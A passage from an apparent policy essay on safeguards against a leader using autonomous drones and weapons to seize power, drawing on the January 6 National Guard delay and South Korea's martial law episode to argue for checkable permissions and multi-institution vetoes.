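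A slow approval can do similar damage even when nobody intends it. When a mob attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the chief of the Capitol Police asked for the National Guard at 1:49 p.m. The Guard's commander in Washington testified that approval reached him at 5:08 p.m., more than three hours later. The House committee that investigated the attack found no evidence that the Defense Department had delayed on purpose. But an official who wanted the attack to succeed could have used the same approval steps to hold up the Guard for just as long.

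Armed drones would have been a poor way to deal with that crowd, and human forces remain the best defense against most attacks on a parliament. But they may not be enough if the usurper attacks with machines. Forethought's suggested ban on domestic use would leave human insurrections to the human army but still let autonomous weapons fight other AI systems at home. A legislature could give the defenders standing permission to shoot down hostile drones, as long as the defenders' weapons couldn't hit people.

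A president seizing power could also abuse that permission by describing the police's drones as rebel machines and destroying them first. The permission should depend on something other institutions can check, such as whether a drone has a valid permit. Several of those institutions should agree before defenders attack state drones, though this would take time that the defenders may not have.

Even an imperfect safeguard may deter opportunists, whom Forethought expects to find among potential usurpers. If the safeguard barely hinders the armed forces, a leader can't easily claim that national defense requires removing it. A president also has a personal reason to accept it, because the defense minister might try to seize power.

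South Korean prosecutors alleged that President Yoon prepared for more than a year and put officers he trusted in important commands before he declared martial law. Several commanders still stalled or refused orders on the night. Once machines replace those officers, a veto would have to provide similar protection, and it would do so only if a leader in Yoon's position couldn't spend a year choosing who holds it.
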